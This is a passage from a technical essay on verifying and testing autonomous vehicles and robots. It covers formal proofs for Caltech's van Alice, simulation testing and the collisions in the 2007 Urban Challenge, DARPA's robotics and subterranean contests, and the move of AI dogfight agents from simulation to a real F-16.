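They limit the deviation, the steering angle that the controller calculates, and the speed. To see why the deviation stays within its limit, suppose the van is at that limit, with e = ε. The steering inequality then gives k₂ψ ≤ Φ − k₁ε. If the engineers choose values that make k₁ε at least Φ, then ψ is zero or negative, and the van points along the path or back towards it. So e′ is zero or negative, and the deviation cannot grow.

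The van needs a minimum speed because the controller's steering angle is useful only if the van can carry it out. With β = 0.1 and Φ = 0.3 radians (17 degrees), the van must travel at at least 3 metres per second. Below that speed, it may turn less than the controller intends, as Alice did at the corner.

### When the deviation stays bounded

The proof holds only if the braking, the path and the controller's timing all meet certain conditions. Braking must not take the van below its minimum speed. Suppose that speed is 3 metres per second, the controller updates every 0.1 seconds and the brakes slow the van by 5 metres per second squared. The van could lose 0.5 metres per second before the controller reacts, so the brakes may come on only above 3.5 metres per second. If they come on at 5 metres per second, they must release within 0.3 seconds.

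Turns must not be too sharp for the length of the straight segment before them. While the van drives along a straight segment, its deviation and heading error shrink, and the proof follows it through a series of smaller and smaller sets. At a corner of σ radians, the heading error changes by σ at once, which can add k₂|σ| to the steering angle that the controller calculates. If Φ₀ is the limit on that angle and the straight segment has brought the angle below Φₙ, the condition is roughly

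k₂|σ| ≤ Φ₀ − Φₙ

The full version also has terms for the sideways error that the corner adds. In the examples that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues plot, segments of up to 20 metres allow corners of at most about 14 degrees. A planner would have to divide a right-angle turn into at least seven such corners.

The controller must also update often enough, for the same reason as with the slider. In one plotted example, the longest safe interval between updates is about a tenth of a second. Finally, when the planner sends a new path, the path must start at the van's current position and point roughly the way the van is facing, and the van must not be going too fast.

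Alice's actual settings broke these conditions. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so breaking them does not prove that Alice had to fail. But the simulated van stuttered when its path broke the condition on turns, which is evidence that the conditions matter here.

The conditions on turns and braking also conflict, because raising Φ₀ to allow sharper turns raises the minimum speed for braking. The team had never calculated this trade-off and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues conclude that the software's design "was not inherently flawed" and blame an unfortunate choice of parameters. This seems a little generous. According to the thesis itself, the planner needs to account for the controller's limits, and better parameters would not have given it that information.

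The proof also assumes that the van is already moving at the minimum speed, so it does not cover starting from a complete stop, which the rules of Test Area A required Alice to do at the corner. It does not cover an emergency stop either, because the brakes must release before the van gets too slow. The team showed how a moving van can avoid the loop, but pulling away at a junction would need a separate analysis, perhaps with a path that stays nearly straight until the van has picked up speed.

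The analysis also relies partly on hindsight. By 2008 the team knew that the steering limit mattered, so it included the limit in the model. If engineers had left it out, they could have proved that a slow van follows sharp turns perfectly well.

### From the model to the machine

If every run of a machine is also a run of its model, then a proof about all runs of the model, such as a proof that none is unsafe, also holds for the machine. The machine is then said to conform to the model, and the model is called an abstraction of the machine. Stanley's steering proof didn't cover the real car in this way, because the real steering had delays that the model lacked.

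The model of Alice has a similar gap. It assumes that the van carries out every valid command immediately, although the real steering took time to move. It also replaces the real limit on how fast the wheels turned with a limit on how far they turn. Wongpiromsarn calls this replacement conservative, since a small enough β keeps the controller's commands within what the real steering can manage. But even then the wheels need a moment to reach the new angle, and the model contains no runs with that delay.

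Engineers can close such gaps by making a model less definite. They can let a van's braking rate take any value from 3 to 6 metres per second squared, instead of fixing it at 6. A proof that the van stops in time then covers both good tarmac and loose gravel. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a clock that may run slightly fast or slow. If its rate can be wrong by 0.1%, it will show between 99.9 and 100.1 seconds after 100 seconds, and the proof has to work for every reading in that range.

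If the model allows too much extra behaviour, it will contain unsafe runs that the real machine could never produce, and the proof will fail. One automatic method for handling this starts with a very rough model and searches it for an unsafe run. If it finds one, it checks whether the same run is possible in a more detailed model. If so, the detailed model has a real fault. If not, the method refines the rough model just enough to exclude that run and searches again. The method may never finish if the system is only barely safe.

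Engineers can prove mathematically that one model is an abstraction of another, but they have to use measurements to compare the most detailed model with the physical van. In conformance testing, they give the machine and the model the same inputs and check whether the machine's response is possible in the model. Suppose a model predicts braking of 5.5 to 6.5 metres per second squared. A van that starts braking at 13.4 metres per second should be travelling at between 6.9 and 7.9 metres per second after one second. If it is travelling at 8.2, its braking was only 5.2 and the model's range is too narrow. The engineers can widen the range to include 5.2, but they then have to redo the proof with the weaker braking.

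A less strict test, reachable-set conformance, checks only that each measurement lies within the set of states that the model can reach at that moment. The difference matters if, say, the model assumes an unknown but constant braking force, while the real force varies. Every measured speed may lie within the predicted range even though no single constant force would produce the whole series. Reachable-set conformance is therefore enough to support a claim about one moment at a time, such as "the van is never past the line", but not a claim about the order of events or the time between them. Both kinds of test cover only measured runs, so a team that had never driven Alice slowly through a sharp turn could have found perfect agreement with a model that had no steering limit.

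Software can also enforce some of a proof's conditions while the machine runs. A program could check each new path against the rule for turns and reject it before the van moves. A control module in Alice's software could already reject an instruction whose starting conditions were not met, but at the corner Path Planner received a report of the problem only after the van had left the path. The second half of the thesis presents a method that generates control software automatically from a precise statement of what the software must do, allowing for disturbances of limited size. The number of cases grows so quickly that the method has to divide a long drive into a series of short problems.

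### Proofs built from simulation runs

Engineers can use simulation in a proof if they know how far apart two runs can drift. They simulate the system from one starting point and surround the result with a tube wide enough to contain every run that starts nearby. If the tube avoids all the unsafe states, they have proved from one simulation that these infinitely many runs are all safe. With enough tubes, they can cover every permitted starting point.

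The number of simulations needed depends on how quickly nearby runs of the system can move apart. Suppose a van can start anywhere within a 2-metre range and the tube may extend 20 centimetres to either side. If the distance between two runs can grow as fast as e^t, with t in seconds, it can grow about 20 times in three seconds. Each simulation then covers only the starts within 1 centimetre of its own, so covering the range takes 100 simulations. If the controller keeps nearby runs from moving apart, each simulation covers the starts within 20 centimetres of its own, and five are enough.

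The difference grows as more quantities vary. With three quantities, the slow case needs 100 values of each, or a million simulations, while the good case needs five values of each, or 125 simulations. With six, the slow case takes a trillion simulations and the good case 15,625. Engineers can therefore run far fewer simulations if they first prove that a controller brings nearby runs together, as the basic version of Stanley's steering rule does.

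The tube must also be wide enough to allow for the simulator's numerical errors and for whatever happens between the recorded moments. The system has to be safe by some margin, and the result holds only up to a fixed time. Two programs, Breach and C2E2, already used this approach in 2013, and Mitra and colleagues reported that it easily outperformed tools that calculate reachable sets directly. It worked for models with only one possible run from each start. Extending it to open models and to a robot's actual control code was still an unsolved problem.

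Size also seriously limited the other methods. In 2013, Mitra and colleagues considered fully automatic analysis feasible for systems with linear equations and about a dozen continuously changing quantities. The model of Alice has only seven such quantities, but its equations contain sines, cosines and tangents, and the team did the proof by hand. Gcdrive's handling of commands has a finite number of states, so a program called SPIN could automatically search the possible combinations of driving commands and emergency stops.

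## What did the 2007 Urban Challenge reveal that rehearsal had missed?

Alice's 300 miles of test driving missed a fault that appeared only in a slow, sharp turn. The Carnegie Mellon team drove its car, Boss, much further, more than 3,000 kilometres in 16 months, and also planned the situations it would face. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes a playbook of more than 250 driving events, each with a priority and a description of what Boss should do. The events ranged from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed intersection. The team usually tested Boss against the playbook once a week, and daily before important dates, to check that new software had not broken anything.

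The team tried new software in simulation or on recorded data before running it on the car. Its tools could record every message passed between Boss's programs and replay them later, and a program received the replayed messages just as it would live ones. Only tests on the car combined real sensing with a world that reacted to the software, and Urmson and colleagues report that these tests often uncovered bugs that had not been obvious offline.

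The team also ran endurance tests of at least six hours or 60 miles, the announced length of the race. These tests exposed a 2-millimetre cut in a signal wire of the Chevrolet Tahoe on which the team had built Boss. The cut caused a short circuit that shut off the car's electrical power. A traffic simulator would not contain such a fault, and a short test drive could easily miss it. The team thinks that without the endurance tests, the fault might have first appeared during the race and ended Boss's run, much as a faulty electronic filter had probably kept H1ghlander from winning in 2005.

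### Caroline's simulator

The Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany entered a Volkswagen Passat named Caroline. Berger and Rumpe (2014), in *Engineering Autonomous Driving Software*, call the team's method "simulate first". The developers turned each requirement in DARPA's rules into a virtual test drive before they wrote the code to meet it. After every step of the simulation, small programs called validators checked whether Caroline had left its lane, broken the speed limit or come too close to something. Once the new code passed, the team tried it on the real car. If another bug appeared on the car, the developers extended the virtual tests to reproduce it before fixing it.

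The main advantage of simulation was speed. According to Basarke, Berger and Rumpe (2014), in *Software & Systems Engineering Process and Tools*, the simulator could run a complete drive through a city in a few seconds, so the team could run thousands of tests every night. A single junction test on the real car took about five minutes and needed several other cars and people, so the team tested many junction situations only in simulation.

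The simulated world consisted of objects, each with a position and a direction. On the real Caroline, one set of programs turned laser, radar and camera readings into a list of objects, and another program used the list to decide how to drive. The simulator bypassed the first set and gave the decision program a finished list. It could hide objects beyond a sensor's range, and its design allowed developers to make the list worse to imitate bad weather or a damaged sensor. But the decision program still received entries such as "car, 20 metres ahead", so no number of nightly tests could show whether Caroline would correctly identify a patch of laser reflections as a car, a bush or a cloud of dust.

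The simulator also simplified Caroline's motion. The planning software described a path as a series of gates, and the simulator moved the car along a smooth curve near the midpoints of the gates. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are three midpoints in a row, the curve passes M₂ at the point

(M₁ + 4M₂ + M₃)/6

Suppose consecutive midpoints are 10 metres apart and the path makes a right-angle turn, with M₁ at (0, 0), M₂ at (10, 0) and M₃ at (10, 10). The curve then passes through (8.3, 1.7), so the simulated car cuts the corner by 2.4 metres. It does so at any speed and on any surface, because the formula includes neither.

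Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues (2014), in *Caroline*, consider this simplification close enough to reality for testing driving decisions. The real car's control software used the same kind of curve, and they report that the car followed its paths with little error throughout the contest, so the simplification seems to have done little harm for Caroline. However, the simulator could not have reproduced Alice's fault, because a car that moves along a curve calculated from its plan cannot run wide when its steering is too slow.

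The other simulated cars followed a set route, or a developer drove them from a keyboard. The team could also put several copies of Caroline into the same world. None of these represented a car running another team's software. The simulator also did not determine which car had caused a collision. Basarke and colleagues explain that Caroline's software stopped early if another vehicle was on a collision course, so they always held the other vehicle responsible. That reasoning holds only if Caroline recognised the danger and stopped in time, which a collision in a test ought to call into question.

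Besides using simulation, the Braunschweig team had a separate group drive the real car with new software, usually every week. After the contest, Berger and Rumpe described a new simulator, Hesperia, that could calculate the raw output of laser scanners and cameras from a three-dimensional scene. This let developers also test the software that interprets sensor readings in simulation.

### What surprised Boss

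Boss came first in the qualifying event, but it had trouble in all three test areas. In Area C, it met a blocked road, began a U-turn and got two wheels onto the kerb. As it backed down, it raised a cloud of dust, which its software marked as an obstacle. The software would normally have deleted the obstacle when the dust settled, but this dust was at the edge of a blind spot close to the car, where the software did not clear obstacles. A branch hanging behind the car seemed to block the way back. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute, until it had shifted enough for its sensors to show that the space was empty. The team then changed the software to treat the blind spot like any other area.

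In Area A, Boss stopped for about 20 seconds because of an error the team had introduced while trying to make Boss's map more accurate. The team had adjusted the lanes to match aerial images and got the shape of the inner lanes wrong. Boss used those lanes to predict where other cars would go, though it did not need them for its own steering. The software predicted that the other cars would enter Boss's lane, leaving too little room beside a concrete barrier.

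Just before the final, the team noticed that Boss's GPS receivers had no signal. It concluded that the most likely cause was interference from a Jumbotron, a giant television screen that had appeared near the start. DARPA switched the screen off, the team restarted the receivers, and Boss set out normally. Later, Boss hesitated on a slope where a dirt road met a paved one. Its main laser scanner was slightly miscalibrated, and on the slope this error made the ground register as an obstacle. Each time Boss moved, the false obstacles moved too, and the software had to plan again.

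The mistake that added the most distance came from the planner, not from sensing. Boss was waiting behind another vehicle at a stop line and stayed there after that vehicle drove off. Before searching for a path, its planner quickly checked that no obstacle occupied the goal, but a bug stopped it from updating its list of moving vehicles before this check. After the first attempt to plan a path failed, every later attempt failed too, because the departed vehicle was still on the list. Boss finally made a U-turn and took another route, which added 2.7 kilometres.

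A simulator like Caroline's could have exposed this bug, since doing so required only a list of objects. But someone would have had to write a test in which the first plan failed and the vehicle ahead then moved away. Exposing the dust problem would have required simulated sensing, and to expose the calibration error, the simulator would have had to reproduce that particular laser's error on that day. Better sensor simulation would therefore have helped with only some of these surprises.

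Boss still won by about 19 minutes, partly because its team had prepared for failures without knowing what they would be. If Boss could not follow its planned route, the software tried a series of other goals, including some behind the car. If the car had moved less than a metre in five minutes, the software chose a nearby goal at random. Urmson and colleagues consider this ability to recover a key reason for the win, although it made the software considerably more complex.

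At the qualifying event, a team led by Ford found a gap in its rehearsals. It had entered a large pickup truck, the XAV-250, running software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, explain that the team's earlier roadblock tests had always included a side road between the blockage and the next checkpoint. In Area C there was none, so the software had no legal route available. The truck tried to squeeze between the construction barrels and a tree in a neighbouring yard.

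The truck also detected kerbs where there were none, apparently more often than MIT's own car did with the same software. The Ford-led team suspects that its better sensors were the cause. The software detected kerbs by comparing the heights of neighbouring patches of ground. Some of the truck's lasers took a reading every 0.02 degrees, while the equivalent lasers on MIT's car took one every degree, so small errors in height were more likely to look like a step on the truck. MIT's test results with its own sensors therefore did not hold for the truck. The team replayed its recordings and adjusted the software's thresholds until the false kerbs disappeared.

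### The collision between Talos and Skynet

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Land Rover, Talos, collided with Cornell University's Tahoe, Skynet, at low speed. Neither car suffered more than scrapes, and both finished. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), a joint study by members of the two teams, reconstructs the accident from both cars' logs.

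Skynet arrived first at a junction with a sharp turn beside concrete barriers. Its software had drawn the lane edges as straight lines around DARPA's map points, which cut off much of the usable road on this corner, and the barriers took up much of the rest. Small changes in the laser readings then made the way ahead seem too narrow, and Skynet kept braking. At one point the software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, creating a phantom obstacle that lasted only about two seconds. By then the software had classified the lane as blocked, and Skynet backed up towards the stop line.

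Skynet drove forward again and stopped again. Its software now ignored the edges of the lane but still found no way past the barriers. The Cornell team had barred Skynet from reversing a second time, to prevent an endless loop, so it started a timer and waited.

Meanwhile, Talos had come up behind Skynet and the DARPA car that followed it. Two lanes merged into one shortly before the junction, and a bug had made the remaining lane about 3 metres too wide in Talos's onboard model. Talos would otherwise have had to queue, but it drove past the DARPA car as if it were parked at the side of the road, and stopped at the line. Its software found no traffic approaching from the left and planned a path around Skynet.

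Talos's software classified everything its lasers detected, including other cars, as either static or moving, and only objects faster than 3.0 metres per second counted as moving. The software kept Talos out of an area ahead of each moving object. Skynet set off again at about 1.5 metres per second, so the software treated it as static. At that speed Skynet would cover 3 metres in two seconds, but the software planned as if it would stay where it was. Half an hour earlier, Talos had braked and swerved to avoid Odin, Virginia Tech's car, because Odin was moving fast enough for the software to predict its path.

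The MIT team had good reason to set the threshold so high, because a lower one would have made the software mistake more walls for moving cars. When Talos drives past a gap between two parked trucks with a long wall behind them, its lasers detect only the strip of wall visible through the gap. This strip shifts backwards as Talos moves forward, so the software can mistake it for a car driving behind the trucks. Cornell took the opposite risk. Its software tried to assign every sensor reading to an object and follow that object over time, and its mistakes could produce phantoms like the one that had stopped Skynet.

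Skynet's software ignored Talos for different reasons. Talos was outside the lane as Skynet's software had drawn it and not yet in Skynet's planned path. The lasers on Skynet's sides scanned vertically, so they gave only a rough position for Talos and no speed. As Talos was passing, another small change in the readings made Skynet's path seem clear, and Skynet moved off. It began to track Talos as a moving object only one second before the collision.

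Talos was turning right to line up with the road ahead and crossing in front of Skynet. About 0.55 seconds before impact, its planner found that Skynet now blocked every safe path. The emergency routine braked but kept steering along the last workable path, which led towards Skynet. DARPA paused Talos 0.15 seconds later, but Talos was still moving at 1.5 metres per second when the cars touched.

A human driver would expect a car that has stopped in the middle of a junction to move off again. Earlier in the race, when DARPA had paused Skynet in the wrong lane, a DARPA driver mounted the kerb to get around it, though there was room to pass on the road. Talos's software could not make such a judgement, because it predicted motion only from motion it had measured. Until June 2007, it had tried to identify vehicles by their size and position. Then, in a demonstration for DARPA, it briefly lost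 track of a waiting car, treated it as a new arrival when it detected it again, and went out of turn. The team responded by dropping the category of "vehicle", and this fix contributed to a different failure in the race.

MIT had rehearsed with another driverless vehicle. Shortly before the qualifying event, Talos and the XAV-250 drove the same course, and McBride and colleagues report that the two teams successfully checked all their rules for taking turns at intersections. But both vehicles ran MIT's software. Two vehicles that follow the same rules can pass such a test because each behaves as the other's software requires, so the test gave no evidence about how Talos would handle a car like Skynet that reverses away from a phantom.

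### One collision or two

Talos had hit Caroline about an hour and a half earlier. The two cars met in an open area without lanes, where Talos was heading for an exit with a fence on its left. Caroline was stationary at first, then moved slowly towards Talos. Talos's software again treated Caroline as a static obstacle, and Talos kept shifting its path to the left to get around it. Talos made an emergency stop just before contact, but its momentum and Caroline's movement carried the cars into each other. Caroline left the race soon afterwards.

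Urmson and colleagues write that the race had only one collision between vehicles. Fletcher and colleagues list two collisions and five close calls between driverless cars. The second count is more reliable because they compiled it from the race webcast and the vehicles' logs. They also include an image from Talos's camera showing its final position against Caroline.

Talos's logs do not show why Caroline kept moving. Caroline's simulator had relied on the assumption that Caroline would stop early for a vehicle on a collision course, but the two cars still made contact. Talos's software also had trouble recognising the danger in time. The Braunschweig team's rule of always blaming the other vehicle would have hidden a collision like this one, to which both cars contributed.

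### The course as a model of a city

In Hughes's terms, the streets of the former air base denoted the streets of a city, and about 50 cars with human drivers denoted its traffic. *Street smarts for Boss*, a paper from the winning team, calls the course a "simplified urban environment" of roads, intersections and parking lots. The course left out several things that a driver meets in most cities:

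- pedestrians and cyclists
- traffic lights
- traffic signs that the cars had to recognise for themselves, since DARPA's map already marked the stop lines
- dense traffic and varied weather

Berger and Rumpe (2014), in *Autonomous Driving-5 Years after the Urban Challenge*, point out that DARPA explicitly excluded pedestrians and cyclists, so the teams did not have to handle them. Boss's software classified an object as a vehicle if it had recently moved and was in a lane or a parking lot. It could not tell a stopped car from a barrel, so it waited equally long behind either. The rule was good enough to win on a course where nearly everything that moved was a car, but it would also have classified a cyclist in a lane as a vehicle. Talos's laser software would have treated a pedestrian crossing the road as a static obstacle, because people usually walk at about 1.4 metres per second, which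 is below its speed threshold.

The course was also safer than a city because DARPA staff followed every driverless car and could pause it by radio. The University of Pennsylvania's car, Ben, began to change lanes just as DARPA stopped another car in the lane Ben was entering. DARPA then paused Ben in time to prevent a collision. Finishing the race therefore did not show that a car could have driven the course safely without supervision.

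McBride and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often the cars failed. If failures are independent and occur at an average rate of α per mile, the chance of driving x miles without one is

P = e^(−αx)

Six of the 11 cars finished. Taking the length as 60 miles, McBride and colleagues calculated a failure rate of α = −ln(6/11)/60, or about 0.010 per mile, or one failure every 100 miles. Counting only the three cars that finished without human help raises the rate to one every 46 miles. They calculated that American drivers averaged about 1.1 million miles per injury. The comparison is loose, because most of the robots' failures would not have injured anyone and 11 cars are a very small sample. But the gap is so large that even a big error in the estimate would leave the cars far less reliable than people.

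Urmson and colleagues, whose team won, call the validation and verification of urban driving systems "an unsolved problem". They knew of no formal method that could prove a vehicle would behave correctly even among stationary objects, let alone in traffic. Engineers could prove a planning algorithm correct by itself, but not the software that builds a model of the world from sensor readings. Model-based design, in which engineers specify a system as a model and use tools to produce much of its software, had not solved the problem either. Sprinkle, Eklund and colleagues (2009), who took part with a team from Sydney and Berkeley, report in *Model-based design* that the method's full promises were not widely realised in the competition.

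The Boss team also warned of a risk in its own playbook, that developers can easily "teach to the test" and produce a car that reliably passes 250 scenarios but copes badly with anything else. To reduce this risk, it held sessions in which people drove normally around Boss without a script. Urmson and colleagues thought that these sessions made Boss more robust but did not guarantee that its software was correct.

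The qualifying event had a similar effect on Talos and Skynet. For the merging test in Area A, the two teams had tuned their software to get into the correct lane quickly, away from oncoming cars. Fletcher and colleagues believe this tuning helped steer the cars into each other in the race, when both were trying to join a one-way road with no oncoming traffic to avoid.

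## What happened when DARPA held contests in simulation and in reality?

Teams in the Urban Challenge chose their own simulators, so nobody could check whether the teams that did best in simulation also did best on the road. DARPA later set related tasks in simulation and on hardware in three programmes, on humanoid robots for disasters, underground search robots, and fighter aircraft.

### The virtual and the real Atlas

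The Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013 opened a programme to develop robots that could help after disasters like the Fukushima nuclear accident. Every team wrote software for the same simulated humanoid, Atlas. *Inside the Virtual Robotics Challenge* (Aguero, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that ran the contest in real time on cloud computers, using a simulator called Gazebo. According to *Gazebo in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge* (2016), the simulated Atlas had 53 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, 24 of them in the hands. The simulated world included a vehicle for Atlas to drive, threaded parts to screw together, and mud that slowed whatever moved through it.

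The simulator had to keep running whatever the teams' software did, with 10 to 40 points of contact at once. It also had to run at close to real speed, which limited how accurately it could calculate each contact. On the contest's computers it ran at about three-quarters of real speed when Atlas walked and two-thirds when it gripped something. The organisers were satisfied with enough accuracy for Atlas to complete the tasks, which is a lower standard than predicting how the real robot would move. The simulator could also pause to make up for network delays, which a real robot can't do once it starts to fall.

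DARPA gave the most successful teams in the virtual contest a real Atlas, built by Boston Dynamics. IHMC, a team from Florida, won that contest. Silicon Valley Robotics' *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* lists IHMC second in both the 2013 physical trials and the 2015 Finals. MIT, which also used an Atlas, came fourth and then sixth. IHMC's results suggest that some of its skill in simulation carried over to the real robot, but the evidence is thin. We don't know how the weaker virtual teams would have done with an Atlas, and IHMC had plenty of time to work on the real one before the Finals.

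The tasks in the virtual contest and the Finals were also only partly the same. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), the official account, describes eight tasks: driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, using a drill, crossing rubble or debris, climbing stairs and doing a surprise task. Teams could also bring their own robots, so the Finals tested mechanical design, which the virtual contest could not. The South Korean team KAIST won with a robot that could roll on wheels as well as walk.

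### Why the robots fell

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast. Operators under time pressure were a bigger problem, and each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task.

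Small differences from the practice set-ups also caused trouble. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it stepped off the rough terrain. KAIST had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, had to adjust settings that had worked reliably in its replica of the course, perhaps because its Atlas was running on a battery for the first time.

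IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs they had missed despite extensive testing in simulation and on their real robots in replicas of the course. One contributed to IHMC's fall on the stairs on the first day. Atkeson and colleagues, who were part of WPI-CMU, doubt that more simulated tests or formal proofs would have made much difference. They cite errors they have found in models of even simple robots, including friction that changes with dust and leaking oil, joints that heat up, and parts that bend or age.

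That list explains why a simulated robot moves differently from a real one. It may not explain why simulation missed programming errors, since a simulator can expose many of those without accurate friction. Caltech's team, for example, reproduced Alice's fault in a fairly simple simulator once it knew which turn to try. Atkeson and colleagues think more time to test on the real robot and the replica would have helped.

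The real Atlas also broke down every few hours or, at best, every few days. WPI-CMU had planned to use the drill with two hands, which was more reliable when both arms worked, but the robot's two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team later called this plan a big mistake. Its Atlas still got through the Finals without falling, partly because its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings. If an unexpected force threatened its balance, Atlas stopped and waited for the operator. When the cage around its head caught on a door frame in a rehearsal, the software kept both feet on the ground. It didn't need a model of the door frame, because it only had to detect that something was pushing on the robot.

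### Two contests underground

The Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, allows a closer comparison. In both the physical and virtual versions, a team of robots had an hour to search unfamiliar tunnels, caves and underground buildings for objects such as backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it named correctly and located to within 5 metres. Open Robotics' *SubT Part 1* explains that physical robots could receive commands from a human, while virtual robots had to be fully autonomous.

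Most of the virtual robots were models of real ones that participants had designed. According to Open Robotics' *SubT Part 2*, each model's battery, speed, sensors and other physical properties were checked. Each virtual team had 1,000 credits to spend on robots, and better sensors cost more. The organisers built most of the worlds from tiles, which were ready-made sections of tunnel, cave or building that fitted together in many ways.

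Rock blocks radio signals, so robots in both contests could drop small relay stations behind them. Open Robotics' *SubT Part 3* describes a model that used the straight-line distance and the shape of the route between the robots and relays to calculate the chance that a message would get through. The simulator also had rockfalls that started when robots approached, batteries that ran down, and dust that added noise to the laser readings.

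The terrain was harder to model for robots on tracks. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes the experience of CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a team from Prague and Quebec that entered both contests. Gazebo could not simulate tracks realistically, so the simulated version of the team's tracked robot had eight wheels and could barely climb stairs. The team's simulated Husky robots, which were wheeled, each explored up to 3 kilometres of cave in a run, while its record with a real Husky was about 400 metres. These distances come from different places, and the team drove the simulated Husky much faster because a crash would not break an expensive sensor, so the difference reflects the team's caution as well as errors in the model.

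### Who won, and in which worlds

Teams that succeeded in one version of the contest, physical or virtual, often did not succeed in the other. Coordinated Robotics scored no points in the physical tunnel contest of August 2019, according to DARPA (2019). DARPA's *Teams Complete SubT Challenge Virtual Tunnel Circuit* (2019) reports that the same team won the virtual one two months later with 50 points. In the 2021 finals, the team MARBLE came third in the physical contest but seventh of nine in the virtual one. A physical contest rewards teams for building robots that keep working, so these reversals do not show that the simulator modeled any particular robot inaccurately.

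The virtual final took place in eight worlds, with three runs in each. Dynamo, a team of one person, won by 8 points. But the result depended on the choice of worlds. Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues (2022), in *UAVs Beneath the Surface*, an account of CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's drones, give the scores for each world. Four worlds used tiles that the teams knew from practice. The other four were models of a research mine, an unfinished nuclear power plant, a narrow cave system and the course of the physical final. Adding up the scores for each group gives:

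| Team | Four worlds with familiar tiles | Four other worlds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | 165 | 58 | 223 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 151 | 64 | 215 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 138 | 74 | 212 |

All three teams did much worse in the unfamiliar worlds, where their order was reversed. Some of this may be chance, since CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's software had scored 2, 6 and 4 points in three runs of a single world the year before. The unfamiliar worlds may also have been harder in themselves. Still, the second column was a better guide than the total to which software would do best in a real mine. *SubTGraph* (2026) also reports that virtual teams got better results in synthetic worlds than in scanned ones, and calls for simulators that can generate a much wider variety of caves.

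The physical winner, CERBERUS, relied mainly on four walking robots, according to Robohub. Drones were more useful in the virtual final, where CTU-CRAS-NORLAB used five drones and two ground robots that laid relays. One of the team's virtual drones flew 3,560 metres in a single run. In the physical final, its three real drones flew a combined 492 metres. DARPA had announced that about 65% of the physical course would have a cross-section under 5 square metres.

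### How three drones came down

CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's virtual drone was a model of its real one, the X500, and ran mostly the same software. Petrlík and colleagues can therefore identify specific differences between simulation and reality that affected the flights.

One difference between the simulated and real drones was in the motion sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The simulated sensor had no vibration, so the team could use software that combined its readings with the laser's to track the drone's position, even in a plain corridor where every laser scan looks alike. This method looked practical in simulation, but the propellers shook the real drone's sensor, and its data were not good enough. The real drone used a different method that lacked this help. In the physical final, one drone's position estimate drifted in such a corridor. The drift corrupted its map until every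 way forward seemed blocked, and it hovered until its battery ran out.

Robots also had much more time to compute in simulation. In the virtual cave contest of 2020, the simulator ran at about 3% of real speed, so a one-hour mission took 30 to 40 hours. During a one-second calculation, a drone flying at 1 metre per second moves a metre in reality but only 3 centimetres in the simulator. In tests of the real drones, heavy processing loads caused delays that made their behaviour unpredictable and sometimes destructive. The team had to reduce the detail in its maps and give flight control priority over other programs.

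The second drone hit a thin metal rod sticking out of a wall. Its software mapped space as cubes 20 centimetres wide and marked a cube as empty when laser beams passed through it to the wall behind, even if other beams had hit a thin obstacle inside it. The third drone collided with one of the team's own ground robots about three minutes after take-off. The software to prevent this had worked in the virtual contest, but the team had switched it off for fear that robots would block each other in narrow corridors.

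In the earlier physical contests, the team's robots failed in ways the simulator did not reproduce. A fuse cut out and left a Husky stranded 80 metres into a tunnel, where it could no longer relay messages. Another robot's motor controllers reset as it climbed stairs, so the flippers holding it up went limp and it tumbled down. Simulated batteries could run down but not catch fire, whereas a real drone hit a beam and landed so hard that its battery short-circuited and burned most of the aircraft.

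One virtual world was a copy of the physical final's course, but we can't judge how accurate the copy was by comparing scores. The three best virtual teams found between 14 and 20 objects there over three runs, or about five to seven per run, while CERBERUS found 23 of 40 on the real course in one run. But CERBERUS had different robots and a human operator, who can make a large difference. For example, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's software mistook a drill for a backpack on the real course, and the operator corrected the label after looking at the picture. To test the copy's accuracy, DARPA would have had to run the same robots with the same software on both courses, without an operator. The detailed reports from CTU-CRAS-NORLAB are better evidence, since they connect particular simplifications to particular failures.

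### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, AI agents flew simulated F-16s in close-range, one-on-one combat. DARPA held the trials to reduce the risks of its Air Combat Evolution programme, which was to end with full-size aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the agents. Its developers trained separate policies for different parts of a fight, and another to choose between them as the situation changed.

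The winning agent then beat a human pilot in all five simulated fights. According to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. An agent free to risk a collision can attack in ways that a pilot would never try in training, so its developers could not put it in an aircraft unchanged and expect the same result.

Developers first installed their agents in a real aircraft in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports several flights over a few days in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The crews worked up to this with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose flying.

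According to official figures, the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the teams reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the three periods of flying. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory explained that agents trained in simulation had to fly "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The X-62A has a safety system that can take control away from the agent, so the team could change an agent and fly it again within hours.

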